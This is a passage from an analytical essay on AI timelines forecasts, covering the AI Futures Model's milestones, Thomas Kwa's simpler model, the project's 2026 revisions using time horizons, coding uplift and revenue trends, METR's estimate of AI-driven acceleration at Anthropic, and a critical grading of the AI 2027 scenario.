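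The first milestone is the *automated coder*, which fully automates coding. At that point, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast does not use the horizon after this milestone. The next milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, whose research taste matches that of the best human and which makes human researchers unnecessary. The simulation ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as a system that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed a typical professional.

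The speed of the last stage depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median settings it doesn't, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling in the speed of research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, however, the doublings get shorter. Some runs go from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more computing power.

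### Why the dates moved by up to five years

With Lifland's median settings, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is more than three years later than the 2025 model with constant doublings and almost five years later than the version with shrinking ones. The group estimated what had caused the five-year difference:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the horizon trend | about 1 year later |
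| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments as a separate input | about 1 year later |

Only 0.6 years of the change came from new measurements, which showed that horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than the group had expected. The rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions. The old model left out diminishing returns to research, so in it, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast for ever, even though ideas should get harder to find. The changes to the structural model therefore made the forecast more cautious, although people often associate such models with explosive forecasts.

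The group adjusts the model's results. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for the automated coder was about 18 months later than his model's, partly because adding time for unknown mistakes had served him well in the past. His forecast for AI that matches top experts was about 18 months earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design and to the wider economy. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are as large as many of the effects the equations calculate.

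In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them, which controls how quickly the doublings of the horizon get shorter or longer, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to give that parameter a reliable value. He built a model with eight parameters and no time horizon, in which software efficiency S improves at the rate

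dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks. When f reaches 99%, each of those tasks gets a hundred times as much labour. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, research then goes about 2.5 times as fast as with no automation and the same computing power. The share f approaches 100% but never gets there.

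Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, so a forecast can reach the early 2030s without a long-horizon trend with an explosive shape. But he based his parameters on other AI forecasts and on asking around, so the similar dates could partly reflect shared guesses. He wrote the whole thing in about 15 hours, and he couldn't test the model on the past because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

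### The revisions of 2026

The first revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of this was a response to evidence that three new AI models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024, and that the trend was steeper when measured on METR's new, larger set of tasks. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

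After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, which is roughly a third of his total revision. He may have been right, but he made the change because the AI model impressed him, and METR's data can't show what horizon the job requires.

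In August the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on the time horizon by adding two other trends. It prefers *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that programmers would become unnecessary at an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other values change the waiting time as follows.

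| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 9 months | 13 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 15 months | 21 months |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 31 months | 44 months |

Uplift measures AI's usefulness at an actual company, and it is easier to estimate the uplift at which programmers become unnecessary than the horizon at which they do. But the data on uplift are worse, because the doubling time rests largely on two surveys of Anthropic staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The 1.25 is a median among selected heavy users of Claude Code, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

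A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raised a more basic objection. However much AI multiplies a programmer's work, the product is still zero if there are no programmers, so even a very high uplift doesn't prove that AI can work alone. Someone replied that AI will take over more of the work until it can do all of it, which makes uplift a fair indicator of how close that point is. This seems right as long as the transition is gradual. If a few tasks prove much harder than the rest, uplift could level off well below 20.

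The third trend is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easier to measure, but it can also rise because a company sells more of the same product. Kokotajlo was struck that all three trends gave similar dates. The trends are not independent tests, because he chose the parameters for all of them and the same model turns each into a date. The group said that its choices might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift method before he chose his values for the full one.

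The August revision changed two other assumptions. The simulation now includes the time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement can help, which makes the fastest explosions less likely. Ord's argument about the time each round of feedback takes supports the same conclusion. The forecasts are also now explicitly conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically possible. They no longer try to allow for government restrictions, so someone who expects a long pause should expect a later date than the forecasts give.

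### November's report from inside Anthropic

The largest recent change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Until then, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

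This revision came mainly from a new estimate that outsiders can't reproduce. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so readers depend on the researchers' judgement. METR's range is also wide, and the same calculation gives AI's contribution as a factor of 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

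thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that many forecasters should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting faster progress. If he is right, part of the sudden shift reflects evidence that the group had previously discounted.

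### How the scenario has done

The group has also compared *AI 2027* with events. In April 2026 it estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. These estimates can be used to forecast dates. A milestone 21 months into the scenario would take 28 months at 75% of its pace and 35 months at 60%. Kokotajlo used this method as a further check on his model and got similar dates for the automated coder, between mid-2027 and early 2028.

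Some individual predictions were fairly accurate. The scenario titled its section on early 2026 "Coding Automation". It also put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, and the group later estimated the gap at seven months. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects and gave them priority for chips, which apparently hasn't happened. The group also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security in the scenario. The scenario's largest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't increased in the survey the group chose.

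This is a respectable record for such a specific story, but the group graded itself and changed the method between rounds. It dropped some older predictions and began treating uplift from publicly available models and uplift from internal models separately. It also lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting date, which made progress since then look slower. In August, uplift was among the measures furthest behind schedule. By November, AI's contribution to progress was ahead of schedule according to METR's estimate. A single new report can therefore reverse the grade on the measure that matters most for the rest of the story.

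The part of the scenario graded so far is also the part that an ordinary trend could have predicted. The acceleration towards superintelligence comes later, much as World3's scenarios look alike for decades before the decline. The scenario's being nearly on schedule in 2026 is some evidence for its dates, but weak evidence for its predictions about what happens once AI takes over research.

### What the combination inherits

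Adding equations to METR's time-horizon trend lets forecasters test assumptions that they can't test with the trend line alone. They can assume slower growth in computing power after 2029, a cap on training or less help from AI, and see how much the predicted date changes. Time horizons, which researchers can measure every few months, replace Cotra's comparison with the brain. The combined model also predicts intermediate values, such as next year's coding uplift, so forecasters can find out whether it is wrong before the final date.

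A combined forecast still has to extend the trend far beyond the tasks that METR can measure reliably, and forecasters have to guess which horizon or uplift would make programmers unnecessary. The model's equations also contain quantities that hardly anyone has measured. The AI Futures Project says that by far the most important parameter for the last stage is the rate at which AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo originally set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Changing only this value in Kokotajlo's version to Lifland's lengthens the time from an automated coder to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years. In August, Lifland raised his value to 2.3 because of an evaluation that was not yet public.

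Fitting the model to past horizons doesn't settle how much AI helps or how quickly difficulty grows, because strong help with fast-growing difficulty can produce the same horizons as weak help with slow-growing difficulty. The two combinations would lead to different futures once AI did most of the work.

A forecaster who combines the methods can also count the same acceleration twice, an error that neither method produces alone. Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year, and the forecaster thinks effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase seems to produce three doublings. But if AI has already raised that growth to 15-fold, a tenfold increase produces only about 2.6 doublings. A model that assumes three doublings and then adds AI's help to future growth will forecast too early a date. The AI Futures Project found this kind of error in its own code and corrected it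 in August. The correction requires an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research today, and METR's range for the total speed-up at Anthropic is still 1.3 to 3.
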